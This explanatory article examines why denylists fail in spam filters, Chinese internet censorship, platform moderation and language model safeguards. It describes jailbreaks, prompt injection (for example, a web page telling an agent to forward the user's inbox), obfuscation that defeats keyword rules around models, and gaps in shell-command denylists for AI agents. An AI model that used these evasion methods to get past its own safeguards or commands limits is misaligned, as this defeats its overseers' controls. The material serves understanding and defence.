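# Why denylists fail in spam filtering, censorship, content moderation and language model safeguards, and what can replace them

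## What a denylist is and where lists of forbidden strings are used

A denylist is a list of forbidden items. A filter blocks whatever matches the list and lets everything else through. The items can be senders, web addresses, programs or people, but very often they are words or other sequences of characters, which programmers call strings. An allowlist instead names the permitted items, and the filter blocks everything else.

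Denylists and allowlists have older names, blacklists and whitelists. In April 2020 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre replaced those words on its website with "deny list" and "allow list", according to Home Office Digital's *Not a black and white issue* (2020). The US standards agency NIST now prefers "blocklist", and its glossary gives "blacklist" as the historical term. Most classic writing on the subject uses the older terms.

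### One message through a filter

Suppose a mail server has a denylist with three entries. The first is an exact word, *casino*. The second is a pattern that matches any string made up of *free*, a number and *spins*, in that order. The third is a combination that matches any message containing both *prize* and *claim*.

Suppose the filter receives the message "You have won a PRIZE! Reply today to CLAIM it." It first normalises the text, which means converting it to a standard form so that some variants become identical. Here it changes capitals to lowercase and runs of spaces to single spaces. It then checks the text against each entry. The message doesn't contain "casino" or "free spins", but it does contain both words of the combination, so the filter acts. Depending on the operator's settings, it may block the message, or flag it and put it in the junk folder. If no entry had matched,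 the message would have passed.

Now the same fraudster writes, "You have been picked to receive £5,000. Reply today to collect it." This message is a variant, a different form of an item with the same meaning or effect. The recipient sees the same offer, but no entry on the denylist matches the new wording, so the filter delivers it. A forbidden item that gets through in this way is called a false negative. The fraudster may have chosen the new wording by chance. If they changed it because they noticed that nobody answered the old one, they are an adaptive attacker, someone who changes their method after seeing what a filter blocks.

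The next message comes from a school and reads, "Prize-giving starts at six. Parents who drive can claim the parking fee at the office." The filter blocks it because it contains both words of the combination. This is a false positive, an innocent item that the filter stops. The operator can delete the combination to let the school's message through, but then the original fraud gets through as well. Adding *receive* and *collect* to the list would catch the reworded fraud, but also a lot of ordinary mail about parcels and children.

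Real filters follow the same procedure with more care. Apache SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter that first appeared in 2001, undoes the encodings used to send mail, converts web formatting to plain text, and turns each paragraph into a single line with single spaces. It then tests each line separately against a rule's pattern until one matches. A pattern that starts in one paragraph and ends in the next can therefore never match, so the rule's author has to write two smaller rules and a third that requires both. The documentation also gives the example of the German word *fügen*. Computers store the letter ü as one byte in an older character encoding and as two in a newer one, so a rule that covers only one form can miss the word in the other, even when the sender isn't trying to evade the filter.

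### Default permit and default deny

Every filter needs a rule for items that are not on its list. A denylist lets them through, a policy called default permit, while an allowlist blocks them, which is called default deny. NIST's glossary describes allowlisting as a "default deny all or allow by exception" policy. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), a NIST publication, also uses the term "graylist" for items not yet established as benign or malicious. Choosing between a denylist and an allowlist is mostly a decision about how to treat these items, and in a mail system almost every new message is one of them.

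Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic argument for default deny in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, three years before the first commercial email spam. They set out eight design principles for computers shared by many people, such as an airline booking system in which an agent may make reservations but not print the passenger list. One principle, "fail-safe defaults", was: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.

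They had two reasons. First, the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the objects in it, and it is safer if those objects are closed. Second, an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out somebody who should have got in, which people notice quickly, while an error in a mechanism that excludes tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Both reasons reflect how hard it is to prove that a system meets what they called "a negative kind of requirement", the prevention of all unauthorised use. The proof has to show that the designers anticipated every possible threat, and the author of a denylist has to anticipate them all too.

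The argument about mistakes applies only partly to message filters. The operator does not learn of the reworded fraud unless a recipient reports it. But if the server deletes mail silently, the parents may never learn that the school sent them a message. Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind a user who asks for a file and is refused. They also offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) counted this principle, now often called "deny by default", among the five of the original eight that still thrive.

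Thirty years later, Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls (programs that control what traffic may enter a network), made the same case much more bluntly. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), he ranked "Default Permit" first and "Enumerating Badness" second. He wrote that listing bad things had once made sense, because when there were only 15 well-known ways to break into a network, an administrator could think about each one and block it. He estimated that the bad began to vastly outweigh the good around 1992. In 2005 a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while he had installed about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine. Listing the programs allowed to run is less work than listing every virus, and it also stops viruses that nobody has written yet.

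Ranum had tried both methods in 1994, when he needed software to alert administrators to anything odd in a firewall's logs. His first version looked for known signs of trouble. His second discarded every entry he knew to be uninteresting and displayed the rest, which revealed faults he would never have thought to look for.

The list of malicious programs has since grown much longer. The AV-TEST Institute's *Malware* page reports over 450,000 new malicious or potentially unwanted programs every day, which is about as many every four hours as Ranum's 75,000. Many of these programs are active only briefly, so much of the work of listing them goes into entries that soon become useless. Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, agreed with Ranum in a column for *IT Architect* (2005) and argued that the list of all possible dangerous things is infinite. He observed that people already apply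 default deny to one another. A bank specifies the few transactions a teller may carry out, and an employer describes a receptionist's duties but rarely adds that they exclude signing merger papers.

### The cost of default deny

Ranum's comparison overstates the allowlist's advantage, because 30 programs is the count for one expert's computer. Cruz (2005) replied that September in *Hacking*, a post to a security mailing list. He agreed with Ranum about both ideas but said that so few organisations practise default deny because the owners of most moderately complex systems do not know in detail what valid activity looks like. In *Markus Ranum an Idealist to a Fault*, Miessler defended administrators who look after software that other people wrote and who barely have the power to get patches installed.

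Ranum anticipated this objection. In his essay, an imaginary executive protests that nobody could know every application on a company network. Ranum replies by asking how a chief technology officer can have no idea what the technology is doing, since planning capacity or preparing for disasters requires at least a vague idea. That is true, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because writing an allowlist requires knowing the actual items, not just having the vague idea that is enough for planning capacity.

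In NIST's guide to allowlists for programs, Sedgewick and colleagues recommend running allowlisting software in a monitoring mode first, to see how it handles routine changes such as updates. They say organisations should expect to need dedicated staff and should weigh the gain in security against possible harm to operations. They consider allowlists most practical on centrally managed computers that do the same work from day to day.

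Cruz also described a situation in which a short denylist is useful. Developers know of a flaw but need two more weeks to deploy the fix to thousands of machines, and the attack has a distinctive form that no normal traffic resembles. Blocking that form takes hours or days and causes almost no false positives. He added that an attacker might still find another way to exploit the flaw.

The security writer Bruce Schneier proposed a more general answer in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting* (2011), where he argued that the choice between an allowlist and a denylist depends on how many people or programs should be let in. An office gives keys to the few people it admits, while a casino admits everyone except the people in its black book. A computer in a hotel lobby can be limited to a list of permitted programs, but a general-purpose computer has too many uses for that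 to be sensible. Schneier still expected allowlists to become more common on general-purpose computers, as they had on the iPhone, where Apple approves each program.

By that test, systems that carry human language belong in the same category as the casino. Even in email, where nearly half the traffic is spam, most wanted messages have never been written before, so no one can list them in advance. This largely explains why text filters began as denylists despite Saltzer and Schroeder's advice.

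### Four settings

**Email spam.** Mail providers and companies that run their own mail servers operate spam filters, which examine a message's subject, body, attachments and technical headers, including the sender's address. Advertisers and fraudsters want to get past the filters, while recipients normally want them to work and can help by reporting messages they miss. AV-TEST put the daily volume in October 2026 at 390 billion emails, nearly half of them spam. Phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted party to steal passwords or money) made up 3 to 5 percent of the spam. The base rate is the share of all items that really are forbidden. By these figures, it is close to one half for spam and around 2 percent for phishing. This difference greatly affects how many of a filter's alarms are false.

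**State censorship.** Governments run some filters inside the national network and require internet and social media companies to run others. The best-known example is China's Great Firewall. Network filters examine web addresses and unencrypted traffic, while companies search posts, private messages and search queries. Citizens and publishers try to get past these filters, and their recipients usually want the message too. Unlike a spammer and a victim, sender and reader can therefore agree on a code word or install the same software.

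**Platform moderation.** Social media companies, game operators and forum owners filter the comments, usernames, captions and, increasingly, images and sound that their users post. Harassers, sellers of banned goods and propagandists want to get past the filter. So do many people with no bad purpose, such as those who want to talk about suicide or drug use to help somebody. Some readers welcome posts that others report.

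**Language model services.** A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of it. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The company that offers the model usually trains it to refuse certain requests. It may also add an input filter, which checks the prompt (the text a user gives the model) before the model receives it, and an output filter, which checks the reply before the user sees it. Either filter can be a denylist or a classifier, which is a program trained on examples to estimate how likely an item is to be forbidden.

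Word lists are still in official use for these services. The Chinese national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, lists keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks as ways to clean a model's training text. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it. The standard requires a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. A Chinese guide from September 2025 on responding to security incidents at such services also includes maintaining keyword libraries among its technical measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary. Under the standard's default permit rule for users' questions, a service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously induce illegal content, and must answer all others.

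Two kinds of people want to get past a language model's safeguards. A user may write a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make the model produce what its developer wanted it to refuse. The user receives the reply, and so sees at once whether the attempt worked. An outsider, who never talks to the model, may plant instructions in material it will read, such as a web page or an email. If the model follows them, that is a prompt injection. Prompt injection matters most when the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending email. An agent asked to summarise a web page might follow an instruction there to forward the user's inbox to a stranger.

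Developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. The update also found that prompt injections were succeeding less often than before, but Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* put the success rate at about 50 percent for an attacker who gets ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that rate would mean the defences stop roughly 93 percent of single attempts. However, an adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent, because each refusal helps the attacker work out what to change.

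## Why one message has more forms than a list can hold

Suppose an operator puts the word *casino* on a denylist as an exact string. A sender who wants to hide the word from the filter but not from the reader can swap letters for characters that resemble them, such as 0 for *o*, or put a dot between letters. Say that each of the six letters has five readable renderings, counting the plain one, and that each of the five gaps can hold a full stop, a hyphen, a space or nothing. The sender can make each choice independently, so the number of forms is the product of the choices:

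5^6 × 4^5 = 15,625 × 1,024 = 16,000,000

A word of *n* letters with *r* renderings per letter and *s* options per gap has r^n × s^(n−1) forms. A sixth rendering for each letter of *casino* would raise the total from 16 million to about 48 million. Adding a seventh letter instead, with five renderings and one more gap, would multiply the 16 million by 20.

Rob Cockerham, who ran a humorous website, counted the possible spellings of Viagra, a drug that spammers of the time advertised heavily. Brian Hayes examined the count in *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007). Cockerham found 3 characters that could serve as V, 12 for I, 17 for each A, 2 for G and 3 for R, which gives 62,424 spellings by substitution alone. He then allowed any of 192 characters before, between and after the letters, and arrived at about 6 × 10^20. Hayes did not find that number credible, because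 most of the resulting strings would be unreadable. He thought it safe to say that at least a million spellings were readable.

Arguing against Cockerham, a poster in the forum thread *Nonsense text in spam emails?* raised a more basic objection to such numbers. Anyone who can state the total must have a rule that generates the spellings, and a filter can use the same rule to recognise them. A single pattern with five alternatives for each letter and four for each gap matches all 16 million forms of *casino*. The counting argument on its own therefore shows only that lists of exact strings fail. A pattern works as long as its author knows all the choices open to the sender.

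But small gaps in that knowledge let many forms through. If the author overlooks one of the five renderings of each letter, the pattern matches 4^6 × 4^5 forms, or about 4.2 million, and misses the other 11.8 million. A sender who picks forms at random then gets through 74 percent of the time, and one who finds a missing rendering can use it to get through every time.

Real spammers used far fewer forms than they could have. Hayes read about 10,000 spam messages and found 113 spellings of the drug's name. He then searched the 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years. The plain spellings were by far the most common, and one version with a 1 in place of the *i* appeared more than 400 times. A list of 113 strings would have caught every misspelling in his sample, but he could have written it only after the messages had arrived.

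### What normalisation can merge

Normalisation does the same job as a pattern, but before matching starts. For *casino*, it needs at most 27 instructions: 24 to turn substitute characters back into plain letters and three to delete separators. All 16 million forms are then identical, and one entry catches them. But the digit 1 stands for *i* in some spam and *l* in other spam, so the filter has to try both. Deleting spaces also runs neighbouring words together, so "We are visiting Lucas in October" then contains *casino*.

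The bigger difficulty is the number of characters. Unicode, the standard that gives a number to each character in the world's writing systems, had 143,859 characters in March 2020, according to *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020). Unicode's own normalisation procedures rest on two kinds of equivalence, which *Data interference* (2025) describes. Canonical equivalence covers sequences that should always look and behave the same, such as the letter Å stored as one character or as an A followed by a ring. Compatibility equivalence covers characters that share an abstract meaning but look different, such as an ordinary T and a T in old German type. The strictest procedures merge equivalents of both kinds.

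Unicode's standard forms don't merge letters that only look alike, such as the Latin *a* and the Cyrillic *а*, which are identical in most typefaces. To treat such pairs as equal, a program needs a separate list of "confusable" characters, as *Stringalign* (2026) explains. The Unicode Consortium publishes one, but *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* describes it as incomplete. Liu and Stamm (2007) warned that spammers could swap characters at random to produce many versions of a message that all look the same to the reader. In *Visual spoofing in content-based spam detection*, Sokolov, Olufowobi and Herndon (2020) used letters from other alphabets to get messages past existing spam filters.

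Deleting every unusual character would damage ordinary text, because some languages need some of the characters that are most useful for hiding words. An invisible character that stops two letters from joining can split an English keyword without changing how it looks, but in Persian the same character distinguishes the phrase "names of" from "a letter". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) recommends restricting the characters allowed in usernames and web addresses, but it leaves the excluded characters available in ordinary text.

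By the early 2000s spammers were combining several disguises in one word. *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (Lee and Ng, 2005) gives examples from real messages in which *refinance* had dots and hyphens inside it, *mortgage* had extra letters and punctuation, and *unsubscribe* was both broken up and misspelled. Lee and Ng tested a tool that writes patterns for SpamAssassin, and it missed six of 12 such words. It did especially badly on added or missing letters, because whoever writes a pattern has to guess where letters will be added or dropped.

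Lee and Ng built a program to recover the word the sender had meant. It was a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which a hidden sequence (here, the intended letters) produces a visible one (the characters in the email). At each step the model can move to the next letter of a dictionary word, stay where it is while the sender inserts junk, or skip a letter. From 160 lines of spam that the researchers had corrected by hand, it learned how likely each visible character is to stand for each intended letter, based partly on how similar the two look and sound. Given the visible text *o*, the program searches for the intended text *x* that maximizes P(x) × P(o | x), the probability that somebody would write *x* times the probability that *x* would be disguised as *o*. It could restore "mortg3ge" to *mortgage* rather than *mortgege* because only *mortgage* is in the dictionary.

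The program restored 796 of 849 disguised words in new spam, or 93.8 percent. It also damaged ordinary words missing from its dictionary of 45,475 entries, changing *corvette* to *corbett* and *dieting* to *editing*. A second version could leave unknown words alone, but it got only about half of them right, and its score on disguised words fell to 92.0 percent. Processing ran at 240 characters per second, so a 2,000-character email took more than eight seconds. According to slides from a talk in the Virus Bulletin archive, this was too slow for a company's mail filter, and a faster method, which counts the edits needed to turn one string into another, was only 75 percent accurate.

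Lee and Ng also tested an easier approach, in which a filter treats any disguised word as proof of spam. A simple classifier that looked at punctuation inside words, the number of unknown words and similar features labeled about 70 percent of lines correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A version of their own model reached 84 percent. Innocent email contains many typing errors, emoticons and strange web addresses, which look much like disguises to a program.

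The keyword rules around some language models have the same weakness. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, found that simple obfuscation cut the share of attack prompts their rules flagged from 38.7 to 0.4 percent. Normalisation raised it to 45.8 percent without flagging more innocent prompts. More than half the attacks still matched no rule, disguised or not, because the rules did not cover their wording.

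### When only the meaning is the same

Normalisation works on spelling because the alternatives look like the original. Someone writing a filter can go through a table of characters and see that 0 might stand for *o*. A synonym doesn't resemble the word it replaces. Hayes gave the examples of "sildenafil citrate", the chemical name of Viagra, and "the little blue pill". A program can convert both to "Viagra" only if somebody has already listed them, so a table of synonyms is a second denylist with the same kind of gaps as the first.

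The number of versions also grows faster. If each word in a ten-word sentence has three acceptable choices, including the original, the sentence has 3^10 = 59,049 versions before anyone changes the word order or rephrases the whole idea. Each version can then take any of the spelling disguises. Unlike the renderings of a letter, the acceptable words also depend on context. For example, *collect* can replace *claim* in a message about a prize, but not in one about insurance. New coinages are harder still, because no table can include them until someone notices them and works out what they mean.

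Chinese internet users have worked through most of these possibilities. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2022) lists 14 ways that users of Sina Weibo, a service similar to Twitter, avoid censorship. Normalisation could undo a few of them, such as putting symbols between characters. It would do little against satire or code names, such as "Big White" for pandemic staff in white coveralls. The 526 people who completed the paper's survey considered satire, acronyms and homophones the most effective. Most were young women and students, and the survey recorded their impressions but did not measure how long their posts stayed up.

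### The homophone experiment on Weibo

*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) measured whether posts survived censorship. Chinese is well suited to homophone substitution because many characters share a sound. In 11.7 million Weibo posts, the researchers found 12,166 different characters but only 419 sounds, ignoring tone, or about 29 characters per sound. Users already wrote "river crab" for "harmonise", which was slang for censoring, because the two words sound nearly identical in Chinese. But once a substitute becomes popular, censors can add it to their list.

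The researchers therefore wrote a program that chooses a new substitute each time. For each character of a banned word, it collects the other characters with the same sound and combines them into candidate words. It then scores the candidates by how common their characters are and picks one of the top 20 at random. Common characters are easier to read, and they are also more likely to occur together in innocent posts, which a ban on the substitute would block too. The program also shortens substitutes of four or five characters, because strings that long are rare in ordinary Chinese and censors could list them all without affecting other users.

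The test used 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored. Using 12 new accounts, the researchers posted each one twice, in its original form and with substitutes, and checked every minute for 48 hours whether the posts were still visible. Among the posts that censors removed individually, the altered ones lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. But after 48 hours, 55 percent of the altered posts and 54 percent of the originals were still up.

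The threefold gain in time is measured against a small group, because censors removed only 31 originals individually, compared with 177 altered posts. Most of the other originals that vanished did so when Weibo blocked or froze the account. More than half of the originals survived, although Weibo had censored all of them before. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggested that censors were less strict with new accounts that had no followers, and that many of the posts concerned events that were no longer sensitive. The experiment suggests that substitution delays removal, but does not show that it prevents removal. A few extra hours give other users time to forward a post.

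Three native speakers read each altered post, knowing that some words had been replaced. For 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of them reported no difficulty. They named all the original words in only 30 percent of the readings, so they apparently often followed a post without working out the exact original words, which a filter that searches for those words can't do.

The researchers then estimated what the censors would have to do to respond thoroughly. If Weibo added the substitutes to its list, the substitutes for each banned keyword would block about 47,000 innocent posts a day. For the 422 keywords in the study, that comes to nearly 20 million posts, or a fifth of everything users wrote, although the sum counts a post more than once if it matches several keywords. If people read the matches instead, at 50 posts a minute, one keyword would take more than 15 hours of work a day, and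 all 422 would need over 800 people working eight-hour shifts. These figures assume that enough users adopt the method for the censors to respond. If few do, the censors can ignore the altered posts.

### Lists of commands for AI agents

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested whether computer commands are easier to list than human language, since any given machine has a limited number of them. They studied agents that work through a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. Users of such agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can write a denylist of commands that the agent must never run. A command on neither the denylist nor the allowlist goes to the user or to another model for approval. Users approve 93 percent of these requests, which leaves the denylist to provide much of the protection.

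Chen and Lin define a rule as a function that takes a command with its arguments and returns true or false. A denylist blocks the command if at least one rule returns true. The rules test only the command's form, meaning the text that the agent proposes to run. The user cares about the command's effect, which Chen and Lin call an operation and define as a function *o* that takes the file system from one state to another, s′ = o(s). Two commands that look nothing alike perform the same operation if they change the file system in the same way. A denylist fully blocks an operation if its rules match every command that can perform it, and incompletely blocks it if they match only some of those commands.

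The study covered 1,709 denylists from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The lists had 13,332 rules in total, or about eight each. Chen and Lin looked at seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner. They had a language model read the documentation of each command on a standard Linux system and propose ways to use it for one of these operations. A program then ran each proposal in an isolated environment and checked whether the files had changed, or whether the contents of a marked file had appeared on the screen. The model could correct a failed proposal up to five times. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so an attacker could afford it too. Many attackers could also read the list they want to evade, since projects often store it alongside their public code.

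For each of the seven operations, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists that tried to block it missed at least one command that performs it. Lists from the most popular projects did better on four of the operations, but there were only 11 such lists, and their failure rates still exceeded 44 percent. Professional developers made the same kind of mistake. Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, which it sends to another model for review. Anthropic's list omitted one that comes with all the common Linux systems. Chen and Lin reported the omission to the company.

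The failure rates depend on how the study inferred what each list's author wanted. Chen and Lin assumed that if a list blocks at least one command that performs an operation, its author wanted to block that operation. But an author who bans a versatile program because of one of its uses may not care about the others, and then the method finds a failure where the author would see none. The method probably also misses some failures, because the language model can't have found every way around the lists that passed.

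Chen and Lin found statistical support for two reasons why lists omit commands they should include. The first is ignorance. For most operations, the less widely installed a command is, the more likely it is to be missing. The second is versatility. Commands that can perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for commands that can perform only one. Chen and Lin attribute this to list writers deliberately leaving out useful multi-purpose commands. That is plausible, but a command that can do more things also has more lists to get past, so the comparison doesn't establish what the writers intended. A third hypothesis was that the missing commands have hidden abilities that list writers could hardly have known about. The data contradicted this, because most of the missing commands perform the operation openly and their short help pages mention it.

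Repairing the lists would take far more work than writing them did. An author would have to add 217 commands on average to block file reading completely, 54 to block deletion and three to block permission changes. Closing every gap in a list would take 180 additions on average and 603 in the worst case. The average is lower than for reading alone because many lists don't try to block reading. A patient author could finish the job, because one computer has a finite number of commands, but the completed list would also block many programs that the agent needs for ordinary work, and any newly installed program could open another gap.

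## When the filter and the recipient read different things

The disguises described so far work even on a filter that sees the whole message. A filter can also fail because it checks a message before a computer reassembles, decodes or decrypts it, and before a person or language model works out what it means. The filter then compares its list with something other than what the recipient reads. Censors in China have repeatedly had this problem with keyword filters, and they have moved the filters several times as changes in technology altered what each one could read.

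### Resetting web connections

In the 2000s most web traffic was unencrypted, so any router (a machine that passes traffic from one network to the next) between a reader and a website could read both the request and the page. In *Ignoring the Great Firewall of China* (2006), Clayton, Murdoch and Watson worked out how the firewall used this access. From Cambridge they requested a page from a website in China, and it arrived normally. When they added "falun", part of the name of the banned religious movement Falun Gong, to the request, the connection broke off.

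Clayton and colleagues proposed that the router sent each packet (a small unit of web traffic) on its way and gave a copy to a separate inspection device. If the copy contained a listed word, the device sent forged reset messages to the computers at both ends. A reset normally means that the other side has ended the connection, so both computers closed it. The firewall then broke every new web connection between the two computers, whatever its content, for about 20 minutes on average.

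This design had two gaps. The device examined one packet at a time, but the recipient's computer joins packets together, so the device missed a listed word split across two packets. The device also let the original packets through, so the whole page arrived when the researchers set the computers at both ends to ignore resets. Clayton and colleagues still thought this kind of inspection ought to catch any evasion except encrypted traffic and traffic disguised in a way that the device couldn't convert to a standard form.

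The firewall also missed many requests that it could read. For *ConceptDoppler*, Crandall, Zinn and colleagues (2007) repeatedly sent a listed word to a Chinese website for three days. At some times of day more than a quarter of the requests got through, possibly because the network was busy. About 28 percent of the Chinese addresses they tested were on routes with no filtering. They compared the system to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates behave because a guard might be watching. On this view, the firewall only has to catch enough listed words to make people censor themselves. That works on citizens who fear the consequences but would do little to deter an anonymous spammer.

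The resets also revealed words on the list. Starting from 12 sensitive topics, Crandall and colleagues used a statistical measure of similarity in meaning to pick related words from Chinese Wikipedia. They sent these words through the firewall and found 122 that triggered resets.

Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?*, later tested which parts of a web request the firewall could read by placing listed words in different parts and in different encodings. The firewall detected the words in the page address and in the site's name, though it broke only about 75 percent of those connections. It ignored the same words in submitted forms and in cookies, the small pieces of data that a browser returns to a site. Browsers convert site names written in Chinese characters into a code of Latin letters and digits before sending them. The firewall didn't decode this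 code, so it could recognise the Chinese names only in forms that a real browser wouldn't send.

The firewall had two lists by then. It always blocked the words on the shorter one, but it blocked those on the longer one only if the request also contained the English word "search". In tests from one machine in Beijing, the firewall blocked 1,221 phrases that the researchers had taken from the lists of Chinese chat apps. 68 short fragments triggered all of these blocks, and "June Fourth", the date of the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests, triggered more than half.

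### What encryption left readable

HTTPS hides most of this content from the firewall. The browser and the website encrypt their traffic with a secret key they agree on, so a router between them receives only scrambled data. When Rambert and colleagues repeated their tests over HTTPS, no listed word in the encrypted part broke a connection. They found no sign that the firewall was decrypting this traffic in bulk.

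The site's name stayed readable, because the browser sends it before encryption begins. The firewall checks that name and resets the connection if it is on a list. In the tests, the names of Facebook and the Chinese Wikipedia triggered resets. Two words from the keyword list did not when the researchers put them in a site's name, so the firewall probably keeps a separate list of whole sites for this check.

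Encryption made censorship less precise. In 2014 people in China could open Wikipedia, but the firewall blocked many of its articles. Once a site encrypts its traffic, a censor on the network can't tell which article someone is reading and has to allow or block the whole site. Crandall and colleagues had argued in 2007 that keyword filtering was valuable to governments because it let them avoid closing whole services, which does economic damage and annoys the public.

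A newer protocol, QUIC, encrypts the site's name too. By one estimate it carried over 30 percent of web requests in 2024. But the browser must send its first packet before agreeing on a secret with the server, so it encrypts that packet with a key that anyone can calculate from the packet. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* (Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, 2025) showed that the firewall had been calculating these keys since April 2024. It decrypts the first packet of each new connection and looks for a banned name. If it finds one, it discards what the user sends to that server for the next three minutes.

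The firewall doesn't reassemble the browser's opening message if it is split across packets. In September 2024 Google began changing its Chrome browser in ways that made this message too large for one packet, so the firewall can now miss the site's name. Clayton and colleagues found much the same gap in 2006, but this time it was caused by an update to an ordinary browser.

Engineers have also designed a way to encrypt the site's name with a key that an observer can't calculate. According to Rambert and colleagues, other researchers reported in 2020 that the firewall was blocking every connection that used an early version of this encryption. A censor can block a message because it can't read it. The section on default deny describes a broader rule like this that the firewall applies to encrypted traffic.

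### Filters inside the app

Encryption hides a message only while it travels, so a filter inside the app or on the app company's server can read the plain text.

TOM-Skype, a version of the phone and chat program Skype made for China by a joint venture with TOM Online, had over 80 million users. People in China who tried to download Skype were sent to it automatically, according to Jones (2011), in *USENIX Workshop on Free and Open Communications on the Internet (FOCI ’11)*. Knockel, Crandall and Saia reverse-engineered the program in *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures* (2011). Each copy contained an encrypted list of forbidden words and downloaded newer lists from TOM's servers. The program checked chat messages against the list on the user's own machine and withheld any that matched. Most versions also reported the message to a server, and the older ones included the user's name.

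A filter in this position reads the same characters as the recipient but can't tell what the recipient will take them to mean. The people who compiled the list tried to make up for this by hand. They included "Lu Si", which sounds like the Chinese for "six four", meaning 4 June, and "river crab society", a pun on the official slogan "harmonious society". The Weibo experiment later generated homophones of this kind at random. The list also included whole phrases from protest instructions and the street corners where protesters planned to meet.

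Because the list was stored on users' machines, anyone with enough patience could work out what was on it. Knockel and colleagues made the program download lists they had altered, watched which words it blocked, and used the results to work out the encryption. The lists from TOM-Skype and another chat program, Sina UC, contained 4,256 keywords in total, according to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. By 2013, the newest versions of TOM-Skype that the group examined mainly used their lists to report messages, according to its *China Chats* (2013).

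WeChat keeps its list on the company's servers, so outsiders can't extract it and have to send sample words to see which ones arrive. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) tested 26,821 keywords taken from other Chinese apps. In chats between two people, the server blocked only "Falun Gong", in simplified and traditional characters, and two months later it let those through as well. It blocked many more keywords in group chats, which reach more people.

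Many of the blocks in group chats came from combinations of words that the server let through individually. One combination was "six four", "student" and "democracy movement", so the server blocked a message from a student who gave 4 June as their birthday and mentioned reading a book about democracy movements. It also blocked the phrase "June 4 Memorial", but delivered a message saying that it was June fourth and the sender was going to the memorial. Any human reader would have found that message more political than the one about the birthday.

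WeChat used to show senders a warning that mentioned local laws. By June 2016 it showed nothing, and neither the sender nor the recipient could tell that a message had disappeared unless they compared chat logs. This makes it harder for an adaptive attacker to learn from failures. The operators also follow the news, and in the first six weeks of 2020 WeChat blocked at least 500 keyword combinations related to the coronavirus, according to BuzzFeed News' *China’s Biggest Messaging App Has Been Censoring Coronavirus Content Since January*.

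Even a program that has every character may divide the text differently from a reader. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program may find a word that a reader would not. *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering* (Zhu, Bronk and Wallach, 2011) gives the example of the Chinese name for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the People's Republic of China, in which the last character of "republic" and the first of "foreign affairs" form the word "overseas".

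### Filters around five Chinese chatbots

A company that runs a chatbot can read the user's question, the web pages the model looks up and the model's answer, all in plain text. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, February 2026) reports how five Chinese companies used this access.

The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 questions on potentially sensitive subjects, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed all 240 versions into each service five times, in a new chat each time and with web search available. The researchers also decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser to compare what each service sent with what appeared on the screen.

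| Service | Company | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Stage with the most blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | Output (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | Input (89%) |

Input blocks came before any search began, and output blocks came once the model had started to write. Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek also blocked some questions between the web search and the answer, and Baidu-Chat sometimes blocked questions during the search.

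If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at input, it did so in all five runs. (Baidu-Chat blocked at input only once.) All four blocked the question of what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, in both Chinese scripts. They also blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a code name for 4 June. But Qwen's input filter blocked two questions about disputed territory in English that the service usually answered in full in Chinese.

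The output filters blocked 349 questions at least once, counting a question separately for each service that blocked it, but blocked only 29 of them in every run. This inconsistency probably arises because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a sensitive name may appear in one answer and not in the next. This would also explain the steadier cases, such as DeepSeek regularly blocking its own answer to "Who is the leader of China?", which can hardly avoid naming Xi Jinping.

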